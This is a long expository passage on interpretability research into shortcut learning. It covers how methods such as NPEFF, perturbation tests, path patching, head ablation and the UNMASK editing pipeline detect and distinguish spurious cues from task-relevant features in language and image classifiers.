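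The watermark component may even do better than the webbed-feet component. Suppose someone misfiled a few ducks among the landbirds before the watermarks were added to the waterbird folder. Those ducks have webbed feet but are labeled "landbird" and have no watermark. If one of them appears in the top 16 for webbed feet, the webbed-feet component fails the test, while the watermark component still passes.

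Real datasets contain cues almost this reliable. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) had language models write new hypotheses using the instructions given to SNLI's crowd workers. In the set written by Meta's Llama 2, the word "Someone" appeared 4,092 times, and the share of those uses labelled "neutral" rounds to 1.00. Llama 2 had probably copied the word from the prompt's own example of a neutral hypothesis. "Someone" is not evidence of whether one sentence follows from another, but if the true share is at least 0.995, a component tracking it would pass the test with probability 0.92 or more, provided its top examples were a random draw from those uses. A sensible heuristic with a 5 per cent error rate would pass far less often.

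Cues left by human writers are often noisier. In the part of SNLI that Proebsting and Poliak used, "Nobody" appeared 592 times and marked a contradiction in 93 per cent of them, so a component tracking the word would pass with probability 0.31. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports an SNLI count in which all 52 uses marked a contradiction, and on those examples the component would be certain to pass. The same component, with the same effect on the model, could pass or fail depending on which examples a researcher ranked.

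Shortcuts that pass the test may be more common in text written by language models. When Proebsting and Poliak trained BERT on the hypotheses alone, it correctly labelled 86 to 96 per cent of the machine-written ones, compared with 72 per cent of the human-written ones in SNLI. Simple classifiers that looked for only ten words exceeded 60 per cent accuracy on every machine-written set, but on SNLI they did barely better than always choosing the most common label. The language models that wrote these hypotheses all date from 2023, and text from newer models may contain different shortcuts.

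### How wrong labels fail a sound component

Errors in the dataset can make a sound component fail the test, as with the misfiled ducks. The probability of passing is calculated the same way as for a flawed heuristic. If 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, a component that tracks a task factor perfectly passes with probability 0.44.

Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 SNLI pairs by hand, 100 for each label, and agreed with 87 per cent of the entailment labels, 95 per cent of the neutral labels and 96 per cent of the contradiction labels. At those rates, a component that tracked entailment exactly as they judged it would have an 11 per cent chance of passing, and one that tracked contradiction would have a 52 per cent chance. Some of the disagreements must be matters of judgement, and a component's top examples may be clearer than average, so the real failure rates could be lower.

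They could also be higher, because labelling errors can cluster in a single component. The 2023 version of the NPEFF paper includes a BERT model trained to decide whether two Quora questions are duplicates. One component responds to pairs that differ mainly in "I" and "you". The dataset labels "how do i become a travel writer?" and "how do you become a travel writer?" as different questions, but "how do i raise my iq?" and "how can you increase your iq?" as duplicates. Of the ten top pairs that Matena and Raffel list, six are labelled "not duplicate" and four "duplicate", with no obvious principle behind the difference.

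The model called nine of the ten pairs duplicates, as most people probably would. The dataset labels six of those nine as non-duplicates. The main fault is in the labels, but counting errors would make this look like a badly flawed heuristic, and the label-tuned test would reject it.

### Components fitted to a model's mistakes

The 2023 version also describes an attempt to find flawed heuristics directly. The attempt is now mainly of historical interest, partly because it used a cruder form of NPEFF. Matena and Raffel kept only the 65,536 largest of about 330 million numbers for each example, rather than compressing the gradients with random projections. They scored 500 examples from 0 (nothing captured) to 1 (a perfect match), and the most common score was around 0.15.

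The model was a version of BERT trained on MNLI, and the examples came from SNLI. Matena and Raffel extracted 512 components in the usual way, then selected the pairs the model had labelled wrongly. They kept the directions of the original components fixed and added new components to account for what the original ones left unexplained in those pairs.

For 41 per cent of the new components, the model misclassified at least half of the top 16 examples, compared with 4.3 per cent of the original ones. Some increase was to be expected, since the new components were fitted to mistakes, but the result suggests that a decomposition of all the examples can leave out many of the heuristics behind a model's errors. Those errors make up a small part of the data, so they had little influence on how the original components were fitted.

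Matena and Raffel sorted the error-prone components into three kinds: correct heuristics with inconsistent labels, completely wrong heuristics, and flawed heuristics that were sometimes right. They list eight top examples for each of three components with faulty heuristics.

| Component | What the hypothesis adds | Model's prediction | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | "Light" before a colour, as when a blue shirt becomes a light blue one | Entailment, all 8 | Neutral, all 8 |
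| 34 | A specific detail, as when "eating something" becomes "eating ice cream" | Contradiction, all 8 | Neutral 7, contradiction 1 |
| 62 | A mood or activity, as when a man who waterskis is "having fun" | Entailment, all 8 | Neutral 5, entailment 3 |

Component 18 is wrong every time, since a blue shirt need not be light blue. But its eight correct labels are all the same, so it counts as label-tuned if the next eight match them. Component 62 fails the test, although the model correctly infers that two girls laughing together are having fun. A search for label-tuned components could therefore keep the worst of the three heuristics and discard the best.

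Matena and Raffel next tried to repair the model by shifting its parameters to disrupt 48 components, one at a time. The number suggests that they used all the error-prone ones, about 26 new and 22 original. Accuracy rose by at least 0.5 per cent in only four cases, and with 48 attempts some of the gains could be luck. Such repairs are also limited because disrupting a sound heuristic cannot fix inconsistent labels, and removing a flawed one loses the cases it gets right. The 2026 version of the paper drops the experiment and leaves such repairs to future work.

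### What the highest scores leave out

Reading the highest-scoring examples is still a standard way to interpret a component, as *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes. O'Mahony and colleagues show how this method can miss a shortcut even when every label is right. They trained a small network to classify white shapes on a black background as squares, ovals or hearts. In 40 per cent of the training images, they put every square on the left, every oval in the middle and every heart on the right. In the rest they placed the shapes at random, so position matched the label in about 60 per cent of all the images.

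O'Mahony and colleagues then ranked the images by the network's output score for "square". The top six were all large squares, with no sign of a preference for the left. They also looked at six random images from near the point where the score changes sign, where the network is unsure. Three of these were not squares but were on the left, where the training squares had been. The same pattern appeared when they raised the bias to 90 per cent, although the network then relied mostly on position and did little better than guessing on unbiased images. Its top examples would have passed the label-tuned test without revealing the problem.

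They also tried the approach on CelebA, where only 0.8 per cent of the training images show blonde men. For each of the two labels, they took the 2,000 images with scores closest to zero. After removing repeats, they had 3,839 images, about 2 per cent of the training set, which contained 55.1 per cent of the model's errors. Some concentration is inevitable, since a two-label classifier makes many of its mistakes near the boundary between the labels. Sorting the images into groups was more useful. Most images in one group showed blonde people with short hair or a heavier jaw, which suggested that the model associated blonde hair with feminine features. Sorting the whole training set the same way did not reveal this pattern.

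O'Mahony and colleagues used that group to retrain the model's final layer. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of hair colour and gender rose from 47.8 to 85.5 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 95.4 to 90.9 per cent. However, a separate image model's output conflicted with the labels of 1,679 of the 3,839 images, so label noise and shortcuts occur together in the middle range. A person still had to decide which group revealed a shortcut. The study covers only output neurons and leaves components inside the network to later work.

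One of Matena and Raffel's components shows a similar effect inside a language model that sorts questions into ten topics. Its top examples are questions about someone's favourite thing, such as "What is your favorite Coldplay song?", and most concern music or entertainment. It also responds, usually more weakly, to questions about a favourite city, animal or file format. When Matena and Raffel changed "favorite" to "least favorite" in the top 128 questions, the average score fell only from 0.259 to 0.196, but changing it to "preferred" cut the score to 0.109. The component depends more on the wording than its top examples suggest. If it pushes the model towards "Entertainment & Music", it will also push questions about a favourite file format towards that topic, which is wrong for them.

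There is still a reasonable case for concentrating on high scores. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examines a feature that responds when the word "board" is about to complete a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. The feature is very specific at high activations but has many false positives at lower ones. Some of these come from the crude rule used to identify true cases, and others may be interference from unrelated features. The paper repeats an earlier argument that interpreting large activations correctly matters most because they affect predictions most. Most of this feature's total activation came from true cases.

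The highest activations are not always informative. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes features that activate most strongly on the marker that opens every text, including one that supposedly represents monetary values and another that supposedly represents weight loss. A classifier that reads activations only at the end of a prompt would avoid this particular problem.

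The argument about large activations also applies poorly to NPEFF. Because the method normalises each example's matrix, a high score means that a component accounts for much of what could change that prediction, even if the prediction is hard to change. In the earlier worked example, adding a low rating to a review with a negative word halved its score on the negative-word component. The top 16 will therefore favour reviews in which one factor acts almost alone. Reviews in which an actor's name competes with the critic's opinion, where a shortcut does the most harm, are likely to rank lower.

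## Testing whether the classifier uses a component

A component's top 16 examples can all have the same correct label even if the component has no influence on the classifier's predictions. Suppose a language model represents the genre of the film under review, and critics disliked most of the horror films in the dataset. A component that tracks horror would probably be label-tuned, even if genre made no difference to whether the model answered "positive" or "negative". To find out whether the model relies on a component, researchers have to intervene by altering something inside the model and seeing which predictions change.

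A test has to find more than some connection between a component and the output. In the 2023 version of their paper, Matena and Raffel applied TCAV, an existing method, to their BERT model for natural language inference. For each component, they trained a simple classifier to separate the model's activations on the component's top 32 examples from those on 128 random examples. They then calculated whether shifting the activations in the direction that separates the two groups would make each label more likely.

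All 512 components had a statistically significant connection with at least one label. So did all 128 groups made by simply clustering the model's activations. With 500 repetitions of the procedure for each group, even a slight tendency is significant. Since every component passes this test, it can't show which ones matter. The size of the effect and the choice of examples are more informative.

### Neurons that respond to one class

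Researchers were already asking in 2018 whether a neuron that responds mainly to one class is important to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured each neuron's class selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activity on the class that excites it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average activity on all the others. A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5.

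They then switched off neurons one at a time by fixing their output at zero, and measured how much the network's test error increased. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the increase in error was only 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so switching off more selective neurons tended to increase the error less. Early layers accounted for most of this correlation, and later layers showed no relationship.

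However, switching off single neurons can mislead a researcher into thinking that information is unimportant. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that this might happen when several neurons carry the same information, because removing any one of them does little harm. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) describes earlier evidence of such redundancy, in which removing two neurons together often does more damage than the sum of removing each one alone.

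Overall accuracy can hide an effect too. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study in which removing class-selective neurons lowered accuracy on particular classes, but gains on other classes often left overall accuracy unchanged.

Leavitt and Morcos avoided these problems by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised the network's average selectivity. In one image network, reducing the average from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. In another, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points. Raising selectivity above its natural level lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

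Training with the penalty could have spread the same selectivity over combinations of neurons instead of removing it. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching each layer for the most class-selective weighted combination of neurons. Its selectivity also fell, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. Class-selective directions may therefore remain near the output even when the individual neurons there are not selective.

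Later work has mostly supported the sceptical view. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests that the selectivity of single neurons may be a "red herring", although it notes a study in which cumulatively removing many neurons made selectivity look mildly beneficial. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing class-selective neurons from a trained 50-layer image network did less harm than removing random ones.

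These results apply only indirectly to label-tuned components, because class selectivity depends on averages over whole classes, whereas the label-tuned test uses only 16 examples. A component that is active on every class but whose 16 highest activations are all on cats would be label-tuned with a selectivity close to zero. The studies are a good reason to measure importance directly, but they don't show that label-tuned components are unimportant.

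### Changing the parameters along a component's direction

NPEFF is well suited to such a measurement because each component has a direction $h_j$ in parameter space. Replacing an example's Fisher matrix with the sum of its components gives a prediction of how far a small parameter change $\delta$ will move the output on example $i$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{\alpha_i}{2}\sum_j W_{ij}\,(h_j^T\delta)^2.$$

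Here $W_{ij}$ is the score of component $j$, and $\alpha_i$ is the norm of the example's Fisher matrix before normalisation. If $h_j^T\delta$ is large for one component and close to zero for the others, predictions should change most on examples where that component has a high score. Matena and Raffel test this in four steps.

1. **Recover the direction.** They use compressed sensing to find the full-length vector $x$ that minimises $\|x\|_1 + \frac{1}{2\mu}\|Ax-b\|_2^2$, where $b$ is the compressed direction, $A$ is the random projection and $\mu$ is a constant. The first term favours vectors with few sizeable entries, and the second penalises vectors that would not compress to $b$.
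2. **Remove overlap.** They subtract the part of the direction that it shares with other components, but only if the two are fairly dissimilar. In the 2023 version, the cut-off was a cosine similarity of 0.35. Subtracting a near-duplicate would leave little of the direction to test.
3. **Change the parameters.** They move the model's parameters a short distance along the result.
4. **Compare the effects.** They divide the average KL divergence on the component's top examples by the average on random examples. The 2023 version used the top 128 examples and 10,000 random ones.

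A ratio of 1 would mean that the change disturbed the top examples no more than any others.

The formula gives the same answer for $\delta$ and $-\delta$, but it is accurate only for small changes. For the review in the earlier worked example that contains only a negative word, raising the first parameter by 0.5 gives a KL divergence of 0.023, and lowering it by 0.5 gives 0.026. Matena and Raffel tried both signs for each component and reported the one with the larger ratio. This biases the ratios upwards, though choosing between two signs is unlikely to account for ratios as large as theirs.

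### How selective the changes were

With SmolLM2, the geometric mean of the ratio across components was 16.5 on film reviews (SST2), 22.0 on the ten-topic questions from Yahoo Answers and 12.5 on the requests with 151 possible intents (CLINC150). Using a geometric mean limits the influence of a few very large ratios. The mean was 45.1 on the trivia questions in TriviaQA, but there the model could answer with any token in its vocabulary, so it was not acting as a fixed-label classifier.

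Matena and Raffel also checked whether the top examples were simply easier to disturb. NPEFF ranks examples by normalised matrices, so a component could by accident favour examples on which almost any parameter change would alter the prediction. They compared the average size of the unnormalised matrices, again dividing the figure for top examples by the figure for random ones. This norm ratio was 0.82 for film reviews, 0.95 for intents and 0.93 for trivia, so the top examples were, if anything, slightly harder to disturb than average.

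With two labels, the norm ratio also roughly predicts the relative effect of a random change to the parameters. The average effect of such a change is proportional to the sum of the Fisher matrix's eigenvalues, which here equals the matrix's norm because only one eigenvalue is above zero. A random change should therefore disturb a film-review component's top examples about 0.82 times as much as other reviews, whereas a change along the component's own direction disturbs them 16.5 times as much.

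The ratio varied with the random starting point of the decomposition. Over five starting points, it ranged from 13.2 to 16.5 for film reviews, so the headline figure is the highest of the five. For intents it ranged from 9.4 to 21.6, perhaps because Matena and Raffel tested only 32 components there, compared with 128 for film reviews. All ten ratios are far above 1.

They also compared extraction methods on GPT-2 Medium, an older model. They could not include methods that work from activations, such as sparse autoencoders, because these provide no direction in parameter space.

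| Method | Film reviews: effect ratio | Film reviews: norm ratio | Yahoo topics: effect ratio | Yahoo topics: norm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 37.0 | 0.93 | 34.4 | 0.87 |
| G-NPEFF | 37.0 | 0.93 | 30.6 | 0.90 |
| Gradient clustering | 3.77 | 0.92 | 9.66 | 0.79 |
| Singular value decomposition of gradients | 14.7 | 1.24 | 5.40 | 0.83 |

NPEFF and G-NPEFF have identical results on film reviews, as they should with two labels. Gradient clusters also pass in the sense that their ratios are well above 1, but the changes are much less selective. One likely reason is that a cluster's centre averages over examples that involve several factors, so moving the parameters towards it affects all those factors at once.

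Each component's ratio compares two averages, so a few reviews that moved a great deal could produce a high ratio even if most of the top 128 hardly moved. Matena and Raffel also caution that the test shows only that a direction matters for certain examples, not which algorithm the model runs on them. For component 20, the test would not show whether the model responds to the praise, the names or both.

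### When a prediction is sensitive to an unused cue

The two-parameter classifier from the earlier worked example shows another gap, which follows from the mathematics of the Fisher matrix. If the parameter for negative words is set to 0 and the parameter for low ratings stays at 1, the classifier ignores negative words, so deleting one from a review would not change its output.

The Fisher matrix is still $p(1-p)\,xx^T$. For a review that contains only a negative word, $p$ is 0.5 and the normalised matrix is the same as before, so NPEFF would find the same component for negative words. Raising that parameter by 0.1 would change predictions on reviews with a negative word but not on reviews with only a low rating. The component would therefore pass the perturbation test easily, even though the classifier did not use the cue.

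This happens because the test measures how predictions would respond if the parameters were different, not how much the cue contributes now. The problem is probably smaller in a deep network. If the output ignores a feature completely, changing the parameters that compute the feature has no effect on predictions, and only changes to the parameters that could connect it to the output still matter. Still, a high ratio is better evidence that the information is available somewhere in the model than that the model's answer depends on it. Switching a part off tests that dependence more directly.

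### A model whose program is known

An ordinary trained model has no known program to check a component against, so for the 2023 version of NPEFF, Matena and Raffel wrote one themselves. They used Tracr to convert it into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

The program solves a miniature version of natural language inference. Each example has a premise and a hypothesis, like "All cows eat grass" and "Some bovines eat plants". The verb never changes, and the subjects and objects come from a hierarchy of 23 items. To decide between "entails" and "neutral", the program checks the two quantifiers ("all" or "some"), whether one subject is a subtype of the other, and whether the premise's object is a subtype of the hypothesis's object. The compiled model has 23 layers and 23.5 million parameters and labels every example correctly.

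Matena and Raffel ran NPEFF on 1,616 examples and counted a component as a match if all of its top 128 examples shared a property that the program computes. In one run 30 of 32 components matched, and in another 92 of 128 did. Requiring 128 examples to agree is much stricter than requiring 16, so the matches are unlikely to be coincidences.

The check is less reassuring about what the decomposition leaves out. Many components matched very simple properties. For 20 of the 32, the premise's object was the same item in every top example. Every rule that leads to "entails" requires comparing the two subjects, but none of the 32 components matched such a comparison, and only one of the 128 did. A researcher reconstructing the program from the components would have a good list of its inputs but would miss this comparison.

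Matena and Raffel warn that a trained model may organise its computations differently from a compiled one. The toy program also contains no shortcuts, so the check does not test whether NPEFF can separate shortcuts from task factors.

### Switching off the heads that respond to actors' names

Eshuijs and colleagues had a different kind of answer key, because they had planted their shortcut in GPT-2's training reviews. They located the parts of the model responsible for it with a method called path patching, which involves three runs of the model:

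- In the first run, the model classifies a positive review into which they have inserted the "negative" actor.
- In the second, it classifies a copy in which an unrelated name replaces the actor's. The new name has the same number of tokens, so the two texts line up.
- In the third, it classifies the original again, but with one part's output replaced by the output saved from the second run.

If the replacement changes the gap between the two labels' scores, that part carries information about the name. The method also controls which later parts receive the replacement, so it can separate direct effects on the output from effects that pass through other parts.

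Across 200 reviews, the attention head in layer 11 described earlier had the largest direct effect, and two heads in layer 10 had smaller ones. Eshuijs and colleagues call these "label heads". The feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, had almost no direct effect. A second round of patching showed that they had an indirect effect by supplying information to the label heads. The first feed-forward layer mattered most.

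Probably the early layer retrieves something the model associates with the name, and the label heads then copy it to the end of the prompt, where it pushes the model towards one label. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the position of the name contains no information about the words after it. A label head that reads from that position therefore pushes towards a label using information that doesn't reflect the rest of the review.

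Eshuijs and colleagues measured how much of the shortcut this route explains. On positive reviews, accuracy was 83.1 per cent with random names and 63.5 per cent with the "negative" actor. When they kept the random names but inserted the actor's activations along the route, accuracy fell to 72.1 per cent, reproducing 57 per cent of the actor's effect. On negative reviews, where the same actor raises accuracy, the route reproduced 69 per cent of the effect. The rest of the effect must travel through other parts of the model.

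They next built a method for tracing a label head's output back to individual words. The score for position $i$ is

$$\sum_{(l,h)} A^{l,h}_{T,i}\;\mathrm{LD}\!\left(x_i^{l-1}W^{l,h}_{VO}\right).$$

$A^{l,h}_{T,i}$ is the attention from the final position $T$ to position $i$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. The other factor measures how strongly the information the head would copy from position $i$ favours one label over the other. The sum covers only heads whose output changes the gap between the labels by more than a set threshold.

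These heads attended mostly to names, so Eshuijs and colleagues switched the heads off. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after. Its figures differ somewhat from those in the earlier table because the earlier ones were averaged over four training runs.

| Correct label | Original name | "Positive" actor | "Negative" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 82.5 → 82.2 | 97.7 → 89.4 | 62.9 → 81.4 |
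| Negative | 72.5 → 73.1 | 31.6 → 61.8 | 88.7 → 74.8 |

The average loss of accuracy from a misleading name fell from 30 percentage points to 6. Accuracy on reviews with their original names hardly changed, so the heads contributed a great deal to the shortcut and little else that the model needed. This is stronger evidence of use than a high perturbation ratio, because the model's behaviour changed when it lost heads it already had.

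The repair worked better for positive reviews with the "negative" actor, which came within a point of the originals, than for negative reviews with the "positive" actor, which remained 11 points below them. Eshuijs and colleagues note that later heads can sometimes compensate for ones that researchers have switched off. So, as with redundant neurons, a small effect from switching off a head would not have shown that the head was unimportant.

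The planted names were also a favourable case. When the names appeared in fewer training reviews, their effect was spread over more parts of the model, and the most important head no longer responded differently to them than to random names. This is hard to interpret, because at the lowest frequencies the names had little effect on accuracy and the model may barely have learned the shortcut.

A cue can influence the model even when it doesn't reliably match the label. In another experiment, each planted name appeared with its usual label in only 80 per cent of the training reviews containing it, yet it still reduced accuracy by 4 points on reviews where it was misleading. A component that tracked such a name would have only about a 3 per cent chance of being label-tuned if its top examples were drawn at random from those training reviews.

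### Shortcuts in use pass these tests too

The classifier clearly uses the label heads, and their response to the planted names is a shortcut. Patching parts of the model and switching them off showed which parts mattered, but these tests would have given the same kind of result if those parts had been responding to a sound reason.

Sometimes they do respond to one. On reviews without planted names, the tracing method gave high scores to words such as "good" and to the "10" in the rating "4/10". Eshuijs and colleagues count the rating as a known shortcut, but someone who only wants to know whether the reviewer liked the film could reasonably call it a task factor. Switching off a head would not settle this disagreement.

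The same is true of the perturbation test. In the two-parameter classifier, $x_1$ recorded whether a review contained a negative word. If $x_1$ had instead recorded whether the review named a certain actor, the Fisher matrix, the component's direction and the ratio would be the same.

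## Telling a shortcut from a task factor

Neither the label-tuned test nor the perturbation test can distinguish a task factor from a shortcut that matches the label throughout the dataset. Calling a component a shortcut requires a standard from outside the model and the labels.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed definition of a shortcut feature, and proposes one. It defines a core feature as one that takes the same value on two inputs exactly when the inputs have the same core label. Shape meets this definition in the stars-and-moons pictures, but so does position if the core labels are just the labels in the dataset. Even with this definition, someone still has to decide what the label should be when shape and position disagree.

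*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) examines how researchers make this decision. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it isn't causal, but very few of the 65 papers in the first round of analysis used that definition. Researchers instead objected to correlations because they were irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, differed from what a person would use, or caused harm. The pneumonia classifier that relied on a metal token on X-ray scans is an easy case because all four objections apply to it.

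Three standards can be applied to a cue that a classifier depends on:

- **Edit standard:** the cue is a shortcut if someone can remove it without changing the true label.
- **Transfer standard:** the cue is a shortcut if it stops predicting the label in other data.
- **Judgement standard:** the cue is a shortcut if people consider it irrelevant to the task.

### Removing the cue and keeping the label

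Editing usually starts with a judgement about which property to change, although it looks like the most objective of the three. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes invariance tests, which change a property that "an analyst believes" has no causal effect on the label and check whether the prediction stays the same.

Correlations in a dataset aren't enough to tell a shortcut from a task factor. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy grammar to show that a word can correlate with a label even when changing the word would never change the label. A word can also affect the label without correlating with it. In a dataset with equal numbers of reviews saying "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad", the word "not" has no correlation with sentiment, yet adding or removing it always reverses the label.

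Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate most of the process, including the choice of cues. Their method has four steps.

1. **Propose cues.** A language model, GPT-4o, reads batches of training examples without labels and suggests surface patterns that the task shouldn't require. It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false, such as a check for "never", "no" or "not" in the hypothesis. A second language model checks the code, and the first repairs it if necessary.
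2. **Replicate the correlation.** Ravuru and Srivastava run the code on every example and test whether each cue goes with a label. They keep a cue only if the association also holds in the 30 per cent of examples they set aside. In both parts, the odds of the label must be at least 1.5 times as high with the cue as without it.
3. **Look for reliance.** They take examples in which the cue is present but points to the wrong label, and check whether the classifier predicts that label unusually often.
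4. **Edit the cue out.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the cue and keep the meaning. The code confirms that the cue has gone, and the second language model labels the new text without seeing the intended label. A cue counts as exploited if the edits lower the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

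Because the cues are executable, anyone can check exactly which examples contain them. People could disagree about which examples fit a description such as "uses strong language".

The first step produced 625 candidates from 5,000 examples in MNLI, the natural language inference dataset. Repairs and the removal of duplicates left 172. From these, Ravuru and Srivastava selected the ten that best combined strength, frequency and precision. The edits confirmed nine of the ten on BERT and six on RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining. The table lists five of the cues confirmed on BERT.

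| Cue | Label it goes with | Share of examples with the cue that have the label | Average drop in BERT's probability after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | Entailment | 39% | 15.0 points |
| They share more than half their words, relative to the shorter sentence | Entailment | 54% | 13.2 points |
| Hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 60% | 11.1 points |
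| Hypothesis contains a negation word | Contradiction | 53% | 7.9 points |
| One sentence has a word like "all", the other a word like "none" | Contradiction | 80% | 10.1 points |

McCoy and colleagues and Gururangan and colleagues had found most of these cues by hand, so the method can recover known shortcuts without being given a list of them. Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa partly because earlier work had established which cues each model exploits.

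As the third column shows, a component that tracks one of these cues is unlikely to pass the label-tuned test. If it tracked the cue exactly and its top examples were a random draw, its probability of passing would be 0.03 for the most precise cue in the table and about 1 in 26,000 for negation. A classifier can depend heavily on a cue that only slightly favours one label, and a search among label-tuned components would probably miss that cue.

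Retraining gives some further evidence that the confirmed cues matter. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT alongside a simple model that saw only those cues, which left BERT less to gain from learning them. When they also gave extra weight to examples that went against the cues, BERT's accuracy on HANS, the test set built to detect reliance on word overlap, rose from 52.4 to 65.0 per cent. Its accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs fell by just over one percentage point.

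### What the edits change besides the cue

Removing word overlap means expressing the same idea in different words. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". To leave no more than two shared words, an editor might change the hypothesis to "A performer gave money to the magistrate". The label is still entailment, but the classifier now has to relate "actor" to "performer" and "judge" to "magistrate". Some of the 15-point drop could reflect this harder inference rather than reliance on shared words.

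Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their edits can't hold everything else constant. The edits also usually remove several cues from an example at once, so the measured drop is an upper limit on what any one cue contributes.

Some edits to a cue also change the correct label. One reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the label, including 45 of the 50 from MNLI. If 10 per cent of edits to a cue changed the label, and the classifier's probability for the original label fell from 1 to 0 each time, the average would fall by 10 points without any shortcut. That could account for the whole effect of negation, but not for the effects of word overlap. Label changes probably contribute much less than this, because the five MNLI failures were mild, such as replacing "never" with "rarely".

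CivilComments is a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, with separate labels for mentions of eight identity groups. Classifiers trained on it tend to treat the mention of some groups as a sign of toxicity. UNMASK's ten selected cues included words for every group except "male" and "female", although the method was not given the identity labels. A simpler method that ranked single words by their association with toxicity selected ten insults and no words for any of the groups.

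All ten cues passed the editing test. Derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, and removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by about 67 points. Insults are surely relevant to whether a comment is toxic, so this cue is hard to call a shortcut. More plausibly, BERT detects explicit insults but misses hostility expressed in other ways. In that case, its heuristic is flawed but based on a task factor.

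Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, provide a way to describe such cues. They define two probabilities for a cue and a label:

- The **probability of necessity** is the chance that replacing the cue would change the label, among examples that have both.
- The **probability of sufficiency** is the chance that adding the cue would produce the label, among examples that have neither.

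A director's name in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency, since neither removing nor adding "Spielberg" changes whether the review is positive. A negation word can have high necessity but low sufficiency. Removing "not" from the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" may stop it from contradicting the premise, but adding "not" to a random hypothesis won't reliably create a contradiction.

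Word overlap is similar. Given the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor", the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor" is an entailment. Joshi and colleagues list four changes that reduce the overlap. Changing "actor" to "teacher", "paid" to "liked" or "doctor" to "guard" makes the label neutral, while changing "The actor" to "An actor" leaves it as entailment. A good classifier should respond to these words, so depending on them is a fault only if the classifier ignores the rest of the sentence.

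Ravuru and Srivastava, by contrast, describe overlap and negation as logically independent of the inference relation. The disagreement comes from how the two papers remove a cue. Joshi and colleagues replace a word with another that fits the sentence, which often changes the label. UNMASK searches for a paraphrase that preserves the label. In its published example, the original hypothesis says that "neither" kind of temple may take a certain form because "no one knows" the style. The edited version keeps the negation without using the listed negation words, saying that the temples "cannot" take that form because the style "is unknown".

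The edit standard is too weak if it allows any paraphrase. A paraphrase can remove almost any particular word from a text without changing the correct label, even "terrible" from a hostile review. A drop in confidence after such an edit shows that the classifier depends on the wording, but the meaning of the removed words may still be relevant to the label.

### Why the sentiment result was zero

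Sentiment analysis is a test of this interpretation. Ravuru and Srivastava applied UNMASK to BERT on two film review datasets, SST-2 (the short fragments used in Matena and Raffel's main experiment) and IMDB (much longer reviews). All ten cues selected for each dataset were lists of sentiment words, such as "terrible" and "stupid" or "superb" and "excellent". There were enough examples to test five cues on SST-2 and eight on IMDB, and the edits confirmed none of them. The average drop in probability was 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDB.

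Ravuru and Srivastava think this result is correct. They argue that sentiment words correlate with the label because they are what the task measures, so a test for shortcuts should reject them. They add that two training methods that reduced BERT's reliance on these words barely changed its IMDB accuracy, which went from 92.1 per cent to 91.9 with one method and 92.0 with the other.

It is reasonable to conclude that these words are task factors, but the edits would probably have given a near-zero result either way. Suppose a classifier judges a fragment entirely by its sentiment words and gives "terrible" a weight of 2 towards "negative". The earlier logistic formula then gives a probability of 0.88 for "negative". Deleting the word would lower this to 0.50, but the edit would fail the label check if the fragment were no longer negative. Replacing the word with "dreadful" would keep the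 label, and would also keep the probability if both words have the same weight. A classifier that ignored "terrible" would also show no change.

UNMASK's editing instructions forbid swapping in synonyms that aren't on the cue's list, but the temple example suggests that the ban isn't always effective. Ravuru and Srivastava print only the natural language inference version of these instructions, and they don't print any sentiment edits. Even if the editor avoided direct synonyms, a fragment that stayed negative had to convey that in some other way, and a good sentiment classifier would respond to it.

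In a longer review, the prediction can stay almost the same after one expression is deleted, even if nothing replaces it. If a review has six negative expressions with a weight of 1 each, the probability of "negative" is 0.998. Deleting one lowers it to 0.993, a drop of 0.4 percentage points. The prediction depends on many factors, and each appears unimportant when the others remain.

Another of Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments suggests that BERT did use this information. When they erased the directions in its activations that corresponded to the eight IMDB cues, accuracy fell from 92.1 to 72.2 per cent. They point out that erasing directions is cruder than removing a few words, since it also destroys related information about sentiment. Still, the drop in accuracy fits poorly with a remark in their appendix that the model had "learned to ignore" these correlations.

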